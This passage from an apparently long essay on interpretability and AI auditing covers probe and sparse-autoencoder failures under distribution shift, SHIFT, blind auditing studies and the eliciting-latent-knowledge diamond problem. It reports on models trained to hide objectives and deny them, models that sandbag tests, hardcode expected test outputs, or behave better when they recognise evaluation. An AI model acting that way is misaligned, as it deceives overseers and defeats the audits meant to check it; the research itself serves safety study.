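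Probes with other labels have similar problems. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) finds that probes for how well someone writes in a foreign language tend to track the language and topic of the text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that truth probes may track properties that merely correlated with truth in training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations.

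### Sparse autoencoders after a shift

A probe detects only the concept its trainer chose. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to turn a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and to reconstruct the activations from them. It is trained to keep only a few latents active at a time. Researchers hope each latent will then represent one concept, and they often have a language model label it based on the text that activates it.

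If latents stood for concepts, a probe that used only a few relevant ones should ignore incidental differences between datasets and stay accurate under a shift. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight of the 113 yes-or-no classification tasks in their study, using shifted test data such as text translated into another language or questions about cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Probes on the raw activations generally did better on the shifted data than probes on the latents.

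One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" did this almost perfectly in English, but its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 on French text. The researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. A better label, "the English phrase 'living room'", would have let them predict the failure.

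Kantamneni and colleagues also considered whether irrelevant latents were making their probes fail. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. Going from eight latents to one raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it. They concluded that the probes failed mainly because the relevant latents themselves didn't generalize to the shifted data.

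Some labels were wrong before any shift. One latent picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another separated machine-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, apparently because it responded to periods, and the machine-written samples more often ended with one. This latent revealed a flaw in the dataset. Smith and colleagues found a similar flaw when a latent for question marks was one of the best at separating their two collections, because only the harmless collection contained questions.

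A mismatch between a feature and a dataset can also mean that the dataset is mislabelled. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in a standard grammar dataset. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. On the sentences that seemed mislabelled, the latent did better than an ordinary probe trained on the dataset's labels. But the ordinary probe had also revealed the labelling errors, and the researchers found no use for the latents that simpler methods couldn't match.

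Smith and colleagues expected sparse autoencoders to help with unfamiliar jailbreaks, but found the opposite. No single latent could separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in training. Probes that used about 20 latents could, but they did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, because the reconstruction had lost information that mattered mainly for the unfamiliar prompts.

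The team suggested that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or may be one that the autoencoder failed to isolate. They couldn't tell which, but this and other studies led them to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

There may not even be one correct list of latents to label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random seed. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in another, and counted them as shared if they pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Only 42% of latents were shared for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on the small model, about 35% of the latents in any one autoencoder appeared in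 none of the others.

Many of the unshared latents had good labels. One autoencoder had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to short strings of characters inside words. So two auditors could examine the same model and produce different labels, each accurate on familiar text. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. The overlap depends on the method, and some older kinds of autoencoder were more consistent.

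In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from known features, so they didn't need to know which features a real model uses. Their autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. In the cow classifier, an autoencoder could therefore produce a single latent for a cow on grass, and the photographs wouldn't show that the label "cow" was wrong.

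Sparse autoencoders can still help detect a shift. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that they can detect minor prompt changes that lower a language model's performance on standard tests. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changed the context, presentation, punctuation or wording of 1,000 prompts and examined 27 autoencoders. Related changes shifted the latents in a recurring pattern, which also appeared in new variants of the prompts. An auditor could perhaps learn how presentation affects a latent and allow for it, but that wouldn't supply a correct label.

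### Patterns people have no word for

So far, a better label has been available in ordinary words, but some features may follow patterns that people can't see at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make a classifier go wrong. For a task with two classes, they let y be 1 or −1 and defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. A feature is useful if it goes with the right answer on average:

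E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is also robust if this remains true when an adversary makes the worst change δ from some set of small changes:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0, where the minimum is over all allowed δ

Features that are useful but not robust help on ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse them.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For example, they would change a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until a standard classifier classified it as "cat", then label it "cat". They trained a new network only on the altered images with these new labels, nearly all of which looked wrong to people, and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

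When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, they gave all images in a class the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled cats. A network that relied on visible shapes would then have called ordinary dogs cats and done worse than guessing, but this one got 43.7% right. The imperceptible changes must therefore have carried information that also applies to unaltered photographs.

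Eric Wallace objected that the new labels came from a trained classifier, so information about the correct classes could have leaked from it into the second network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that only the imperceptible patterns could have carried that information. They acknowledged that their explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out those that exploit a blind spot in one network's weights rather than a pattern in the data. In such cases, the feature may have no property of the data to track.

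The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that the useful patterns might be artifacts, meaning systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch. A listener who thinks the horn itself has changed is mistaken, but one who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. Similarly, a pattern that a network's own processing creates could predict the right answer and still mislead anyone who took it for a property of dogs. Buckner leaves open the possibility that networks are instead detecting something real that people can't perceive, just as some birds see colors that we don't.

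He suggests looking for the same feature with many different methods, since one that keeps appearing is less likely to be an artifact. Many of the latents that Paulo and Belrose found look suspect by this test, because changing the seed was enough to remove them. The imperceptible patterns do better, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with a different design, though broadly similar networks might share an artifact.

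Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. People may still be able to use the patterns to make forecasts. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks of five designs on the images whose labels had been changed in a fixed way. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. The researchers could therefore relate this kind of failure to reliance on a pattern that nobody could name.

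A claim about what a feature tracks doesn't have to describe the pattern in ordinary words if there is another way to detect it. An auditor with labelled photographs from a new place could use a network to measure how often the pattern occurs there and whether it still correlates with the right answers. But if the auditor has only a farmer's description of the place, an unnamed pattern is of little use, because the farmer can't report on it.

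Knowing where a pattern comes from can partly make up for this. Buckner's example is the faint checkerboard that early image-generating networks left in their pictures. Researchers traced it to certain network settings and could then predict when it would appear. An auditor who knew that a classifier relied on a pattern produced by one type of camera would have good reason to expect trouble with images from another type, even if nobody could say what the pattern looked like.

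### When the feature itself seems to change

The labels above failed because they were inaccurate. A more serious problem for the tracking view would be a feature that tracks one property in familiar situations and a different one after the shift.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for this in Gemma 3, a family of language models. They gave the largest version yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and recorded its activations on the answers "Yes" and "No". A probe on these activations learned to separate factual from non-factual answers. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the researchers' measure is

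margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)], summed over all questions

The margin is positive when factual answers score higher and negative when the order reverses.

The margin was clearly positive when nothing came before the question. The researchers then added a short exchange before the question, in which the user announced "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers. The margin became negative. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

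Lampinen and colleagues saw that the label might be wrong. The direction could follow whichever answer the model represents as expected, which on ordinary questions is usually the factual one. So they retrained the probe with opposite-day prompts included, so that the direction had to mark factual answers in both settings.

They then replayed two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Many questions about consciousness have no agreed answer, but the researchers chose the chakra conversation partly because its questions are less ambiguous. The effect was similar whether the model had taken part in the conversation or others had written it as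 a script.

Suppose an auditor had tested the second probe on hundreds of questions, with and without the opposite-day prompt, and labelled its direction "factual". The evidence would have supported the label well, but using it during the chakra conversation would still have led to wrong forecasts about the questions being discussed. Some of the attention heads that Li and colleagues studied also changed what they favored between familiar and unfamiliar bracket strings.

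If what a feature tracks depends on the environment, evidence from before a shift supports the feature's label only in similar environments. The tracking view was meant to support forecasts about environments nobody had sampled. But to use the label in a new environment, an auditor has to know whether that environment is similar in the relevant ways, which is a large part of what the label was supposed to tell them.

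### Was the label wrong from the start?

A defender of tracking can reply that the feature never changed. A network with fixed weights computes the same function of its whole input before and after a shift, and a language model's input includes the earlier conversation. The direction therefore tracks the same property throughout, if we allow sufficiently complicated properties. On this view, "factual" was too coarse a label, just as "mentions of living rooms" was.

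The reply is correct, but it is too easy to make. Buckner connects the imperceptible patterns with a puzzle about emeralds from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time fits both "green" and "grue", but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds examined later. We could similarly protect a failed label by adding an exception. "Factual, except in conversations about chakras, where it is the reverse" fits the results but doesn't predict how the feature will behave in conversations about astrology.

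If we keep adding exceptions to a label, the only version certain to stay true is a full statement of the function the network computes. That is a narrow description, so we would have conceded the argument to Fodor's side. A revised label supports the tracking view only if it is much shorter than that full statement and someone has used it to predict new cases before seeing the results.

To tell the two diagnoses apart, the auditor can start with inputs from before the shift. If the label was always wrong, a test that separates the candidate properties should reveal this without any change of environment. The "living room" latent fails such a test when someone types the French phrase, and Wang and colleagues' probes fail one on requests about bread. If the feature follows the labelled property on every such test before the shift, the auditor can keep the question and answer fixed and change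 only the text before them. A reversal then suggests that the context affects what the feature follows. Lampinen and colleagues' second probe is closer to this pattern, though they had separated factual answers from expected ones in only one way.

Intervening on the feature provides a different kind of evidence. If pushing the activations along the direction has the same effect on the model's answers before and after the shift, the feature is probably still doing the same job, and a better label might describe that job, such as always marking the answer the model is about to endorse. If the effect changes too, it is harder to believe that one simple label was right all along. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along a direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation, which counts against the simplest version of the reply.

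A third possibility is that the model still represents the property, but the old probe no longer reads it correctly. Suppose a toy network stores three properties in two numbers: a cow adds (1, 0), grass adds (0, 1) and sand adds (−0.6, −0.8). The training pictures show pastures with and without cows, and empty beaches. A probe that labels a picture "cow" when the first number is above 0.5 gets all of them right, since the first number is 1 with a cow, 0 for an empty pasture and −0.6 for an empty beach. A cow on a beach gives (0.4, −0.8), so the probe misses it, even though the cow still adds (1, 0). A new probe that subtracts half the second number from the first, with a threshold of 0.25, would classify all of these pictures correctly, including the cow on the beach.

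*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies this kind of failure in networks that represent more properties than their activations have dimensions, when an input combines those properties in a new way. It shows that in some cases no linear probe can separate the answers, even though the underlying properties are simple.

The auditor can check for a misread property by training a new probe on data from after the shift. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) did this with probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one kind of task did badly on others, especially when the answers were long, but probes trained and tested on the same data still did well. The activations still contained information about correctness, but their relation to it had changed. This check needs labelled examples from the new environment, so the auditor can use it to explain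 a failed forecast but not to make a forecast before the shift.

The defender's point about fixed weights also doesn't apply when developers train a model further. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared models from four families with their later versions, and found that the direction for harmful requests had turned by up to 35 degrees. Probes from the earlier versions still ranked prompts about as well on the later ones, so a change inside the model doesn't always make a label false.

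Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role in the conversations. A more precise label might then be "what the current speaker would count as true". If that label is right, the readings should swing back and forth when two speakers disagree, and they did in a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious. The effect should also be weaker when similar content appears in something clearly presented as a science-fiction story, and it was. Because it fits these results, the new label does more than explain away the old one's failure, but a harder test would be to use it to forecast readings on topics and speakers that had no part in suggesting it.

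## What an auditor needs to know

An auditor can't wait until every feature has a reliable label, because somebody has to decide whether to use the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI company as a rigorous check of its safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices, by outsiders with access to unpublished information. Such an audit covers much more than the model, including theft and how the company makes decisions. The part that depends on forecasting is the claim that a model will behave acceptably in a stated range of environments.

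### What an audit asserts

In the earlier notation for error rates, the auditor asserts that

Rₑ(f) ≤ ε for every environment e in E

where f is the model, ε is the highest acceptable error rate and E is the set of environments that the audit covers. To argue for this without testing every environment, the auditor needs a claim about the model, a claim about the environments and a link between them.

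A hypothetical recruitment firm uses a classifier to sort short biographies into nurses and professors, with equal numbers of each. In the training data, all the nurses were women and all the professors were men. An auditor finds that the classifier returns "nurse" when activity along a certain direction is high and "professor" when it is low. This is a claim about the model, and a narrow description covers all of it.

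The firm is about to expand into a region where 70% of nurses and 50% of professors are women. This is a claim about the environment, and the auditor could not learn it by studying the network. To predict the classifier's behavior from this claim and the one about the direction, the auditor also needs to know that the direction is high for biographies of women. The auditor can then work out that the classifier will be right about 70% of the nurses and 50% of the professors, or 60% overall, although it scored 100% in training.

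The link can be wrong even if the other two claims are right. Perhaps the direction is high when a biography contains "she" or "her". This makes no difference as long as people write in the third person. In a region where people write in the first person ("I trained in Leeds"), the direction would stay low and the classifier would call everyone a professor. Its accuracy would be 50%, but an auditor who had labelled the direction "woman" would still forecast 60%.

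### Removing what a person judges irrelevant

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a classifier much like this one. They trained it on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but it answered "professor" for men and "nurse" for women 87.4% of the time.

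Their repair method, called SHIFT, needs no labelled examples in which profession and gender come apart. It starts with a list of features from sparse autoencoders. For each feature a, the researchers estimate how the classifier's loss m on a biography x would change if they set that feature to zero:

IE(m; a; x) = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. "Do" means that the researchers set the value themselves. Running the network again for every feature would take too long, so they approximate each feature's effect from the slope of m as a changes. They kept only the 67 features with large effects.

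The researchers then examined all 67 features by hand, reading the passages that activated each one most strongly and checking which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set these to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original biographies.

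| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Profession correct in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using the balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The last column is the most useful for an audit. If regions differ only in how many people belong to each group, accuracy in any region is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest of them. Accuracy is therefore at least 24.4% for the original classifier and 89.0% for the repaired one in every such region, including untested ones. These minimums no longer hold if the biographies within a group also change, as they would if people switched to the first person.

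Finding the 67 features took only the network and its training data. Deciding which to remove took two more judgments: that a given feature responds to signs of a person's gender, which is a claim about what it tracks, and that gender shouldn't count when deciding whether someone is a nurse. The training data couldn't have supported the second judgment, since gender predicted every label perfectly. Marks and colleagues say such signals are a problem because they are unintended, rather than because they predict badly.

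These judgments were good. The researchers also tried removing the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set, which requires labels that SHIFT doesn't need. This did no better than SHIFT on average and worse for the worst group. But Marks and colleagues had built the dataset around gender, so they presumably knew what to look for. An auditor searching for an unknown cue has a harder job. SHIFT also depends on features that a person can interpret. When the researchers tried it with single neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

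The later paper *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search that takes much less computing time than SHIFT and reaches comparable accuracy on the same kind of data with fewer features. That should leave a person with fewer features to judge, though they would still have to make the same kind of judgments.

### Audits in which nobody knows what to look for

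Blind audits test whether people can find a problem that nobody has described to them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Samuel Marks and others ran in 2025. They gave a model an objective that involved reward hacking (earning a high training score in ways its developers didn't intend) and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

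This shows that a blind audit can succeed, but it gives little evidence about false alarms, since the teams had no harmless models to clear. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some harmless models. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could have, while the others merely had odd habits such as switching languages. A second team tried to identify the models that were underperforming on purpose, but couldn't do so reliably even with access to the models' internals.

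Human teams are hard to assemble and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

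The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best added tool, which did not use the model's internals. With this tool, another model wrote many varied pieces of text, the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format, and the tool returned all the results.

Tools that read or altered activations helped only on some models. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models a behavior with documents that described it, and others with sample conversations. They also trained models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. On models taught with documents and given the weaker training, the success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% across five such tools. On models given the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

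Two cases suggest why a correct feature label might not lead to a correct finding. In the first, a model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this behavior, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. In the second, a model was selectively critical of AI regulation. The investigator's success rose from one run in 16 to eight in 16 with features related to regulation, and to 15 in 16 with two tools that did not use the model's internals.

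Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more capable investigators might make better use of such evidence. They also note that this kind of narrow training changes a small, fairly readable part of a model, so harmful behavior that develops more gradually may be harder to find than anything in their collection.

### What internals add to a forecast

Finding a hidden behavior and forecasting what a model will do next are different tasks. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured forecasting directly in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each copy followed its own hidden rule, a decision tree that used one to four of the facts. A predictor built from two other language models received ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted that copy's decisions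 on new cases.

The researchers also trained some copies of the model to explain their decisions accurately, some to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and some to give no explanation. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Accurate explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
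| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations were accurate, asking for them worked best. Otherwise, the best tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a decision. Relevance patching and a simpler gradient-based method were the only internal tools that reliably helped. Zhong and colleagues found that these two mostly distinguished facts that affected the decision from facts that didn't. The other tools mostly detected which fact was present rather than whether the model used it, or detected nothing useful. The sparse autoencoder's scores were no better than chance at showing whether a fact mattered.

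The gain looks smaller next to a simple program that used no internals and took a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten known decisions. The program was right 77.1% of the time without explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones, which is close to relevance patching. Knowing what kind of rule to expect therefore helped almost as much as using the model's internals, though an auditor of a real model would rarely have that knowledge.

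*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behavior that nobody had planted. For example, the researchers gave the language model Gemma 3 27B a function that adds 2 to a random whole number from 0 to 9. Gemma answered that the result would be between 2 and 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Gemma had apparently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

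The researchers collected many such cases with an AI investigator that edited prompts and measured the effect. They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. Opus 4.8 could also use one of three tools that read activations. The first answered questions about the activations, the second described them in words, and the third listed labelled features from a sparse autoencoder.

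None of the tools improved the forecasts for either model studied, and this held when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the forecasts. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt to be edited and the behavior, but almost never a connection between them. For the tool that described activations in words, an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behavior.

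This need not conflict with the success of Huang and colleagues in predicting errors from internal variables, because they already knew how the model did each task, and their best method copied activations from one run into another. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only reading activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment being forecast. Their result therefore counts against reading activations without a known mechanism, but leaves open whether tracing the connections inside a model would work better.

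### When testing is enough

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let D be the decisions an auditor has already seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If the auditor makes the best possible use of whatever is available, then

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows the rest. If the known decisions already settle what the model will do with new inputs, I is zero and no tool can help. If I is 0.005 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms), the tool can add at most five percentage points.

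This supports the case for behavioral testing. If the recruitment firm can get labelled biographies from every region, the auditor can test the classifier in each one, and examining its internals would add little. Internals might still show how to repair the classifier, as SHIFT did. In the experiments, relevance patching also improved forecasts most when the predictor had seen few decisions. With three known decisions instead of ten, the improvement over using the decisions alone grew to about ten points in the copies with no explanation or a misleading one.

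An auditor can't sample some environments even in principle. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points to evidence that capable models can recognize a test and behave better during it. For such a model, the move from testing to use is a distribution shift, and an auditor can't collect examples of its behavior after the shift, because collecting them is a test. Good test results are then weak evidence that the model will behave well in use.

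The paper proposes training a probe to distinguish tests from real use, using the activations that govern the model's decisions. If the probe does better than chance, the model has access to information about which situation it is in. This could be a useful warning, but as with any probe, an auditor would have to intervene on the activations to learn whether the model's behavior depends on that information.

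Barez and colleagues argue that behavioral safety measures aren't robust to deception by a model, but they also warn that studying internals can create false confidence when the resulting understanding is partial or mistaken. Karvonen and colleagues add that internal tools are most valuable where nothing else can check their output. In those cases, it is also hard to measure whether the tools work. Their benchmark is only a stand-in for such cases, since anyone who can run the model could check the answer by trying the edit. A tool's failure on the benchmark is still a bad sign for harder questions, because they require the same kind of explanation.

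Both benchmarks test predictions of what a model will do, but not predictions of whether it will be right in a new setting, so they mainly test methods of supporting the claim about the model.

### Making the forecast checkable

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An auditor can meet that standard only by writing down the forecast before the results come in, with enough detail that someone else could declare it wrong. For the repaired biography classifier, the record might look like this:

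| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact weights, with 55 features removed and the classifier retrained |
| Environments | Third-person biographies in English, with any share of women in either profession |
| Forecast | At least 85% correct in each of the four groups, in every region |
| Claim about features | The remaining features respond to words about a person's work |
| Evidence for the claim | The passages that activate each feature, and the effect of removing it |
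| Rival claim | Some remaining features still follow gender, in which case male nurses will do much worse than female nurses |
| Forecast from testing alone | At least 89% correct if only the mix of groups changes |
| Correct answer | The job in the employer's records, not a reader's guess |
| Conditions that end the forecast | Retraining, a new language or first-person biographies |

The rival claim lets an auditor test the label separately from the classifier. High accuracy in a region where nearly all nurses are women is consistent with both claims, but testing in a region with many male nurses would distinguish them. With 400 biographies from each group, the measured accuracy would usually be within about three points of a true figure near 89%, so a drop to 70% in one group would be obvious.

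If the auditor records the forecast from testing alone, people can check later whether the internal evidence added anything. In this example it may not have, because the balanced test already supports the same conclusion. The internal evidence would count for more if it led the auditor to predict a drop in accuracy under a condition the test didn't cover, such as first-person biographies, and that drop then occurred.

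Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust their models and the surrounding software, and users change their behavior. So someone has to monitor the conditions in the last row. Some are easy to check in the firm's records, such as whether it has retrained the classifier. But someone has to keep reading the biographies to notice a change in how people write.

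The record should also state what the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and they consider the highest two not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. If the recruitment firm supplied the test biographies, the auditor should say so, because the firm could have left out the regions where its classifier does badly.

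## Eliciting what a model knows when two reporters agree in training

An auditor could also ask the model itself, but Zhong and colleagues found that this helps only if the model's explanations are accurate. People can train a model to answer accurately when they can check its answers. But an auditor may most need answers that nobody can check, even if the model's internal activity contains them.

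Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out this problem with a story about a diamond.

### The diamond and the camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond with so many sensors and devices that no person could operate them well, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good some of the predicted videos look, a model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would look good.

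People can understand the simplest action sequences but not the complicated ones that the search may find. One of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, so the system might choose that sequence. Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding more cameras, because the owners would have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

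If the predictor predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a thief will put up a picture, the picture must affect its calculations somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider attaching a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on situations where they can tell what happened. For example, they could let a much weaker AI operate the vault, so that any tampering would be obvious. They would hope that the reporter also answers correctly in situations they can't follow.

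### Two reporters with the same training loss

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor is a Bayes net, a set of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables whose arrows point to it. Some variables might represent large things, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and others small things, such as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fills in the actions and the first part of the video, computes the probabilities of everything else, and outputs the second part of the video. A real network would be messier, but the researchers think a good training method should at least work in this simple case.

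The people who label the training examples also have a Bayes net in their heads, with different variables. They look at the actions and both parts of the video, infer what probably happened, and answer the question from that.

The direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the person's. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each position (x, y, z), while the person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks which of these places that position is in. It is honest in the sense that it reports what the predictor has inferred.

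The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video. It answers with what a person would conclude from seeing them.

Let z be everything the predictor has worked out, v(z) the predicted video, and a the actions. For a given question, the direct translator's answer is T(z) and the human simulator's is H(v(z), a). Training reduces the total loss

Σ L(answerᵢ, yᵢ), summed over all training situations i

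where yᵢ is the person's answer and L is zero if the reporter's answer matches it. The person's answer came from the video and the actions, so if the predicted video is accurate, H always matches. If the person and the predictor were also right about what happened every time, T always matches too, and both reporters have a loss of zero.

The table shows how the two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Only the first two situations occur in training.

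| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture in front of the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If people mislabel ten of 1,000 training situations, the human simulator reproduces all ten mistakes and has a loss of zero, while the direct translator answers those ten correctly and has a higher loss.

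Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. This finds weaknesses quickly, but it doesn't show how likely a failure is, and they don't claim that training would produce the human simulator. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

### A shortcut that nobody can label

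The human simulator relies on a shortcut, like the cow classifier that used grass. Its answers track what a viewer would believe, while the direct translator's answers track whether the diamond is there, provided that the predictor does too. The viewer's belief is correct in training, but tampering with the camera can make it wrong. An auditor who suspects that a classifier uses grass can photograph a cow on sand and label the picture correctly. But in the vault, a person watching the video would mislabel the situations in which the two reporters disagree.

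People can get correct labels for some of these situations. One person could operate the vault and try to fool another, and the reporter could then learn from the operator's answers instead of the viewer's. That would penalize a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But as Christiano and colleagues point out, a reporter could instead imitate a viewer who checks for every trick people could have thought of. That reporter would match all the operator's labels but still miss a theft that depended on physics nobody understands.

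The story assumes that the predictor in some sense knows where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list signs of it. One sign is that a feature of the computation correlates robustly with the thing in the world, and the model achieves a lower loss because of this correlation. This resembles the accounts of tracking that require a system to exploit a correspondence.

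Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that carrying information isn't enough for belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs about it. A false belief is defective, but the states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they lead to bad predictions, so a false but simple picture of the world might serve such a model well. Like Williams, they think further training can change this.

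Their argument gives us reason to be cautious about the vault whether or not we describe the predictor as having beliefs. Training rewards the predictor for predicting the video correctly, so it may have only a rough model of events that never affect the video. Even a perfect direct translator would pass on any mistakes in that model.

### Telling the reporters apart from the inside

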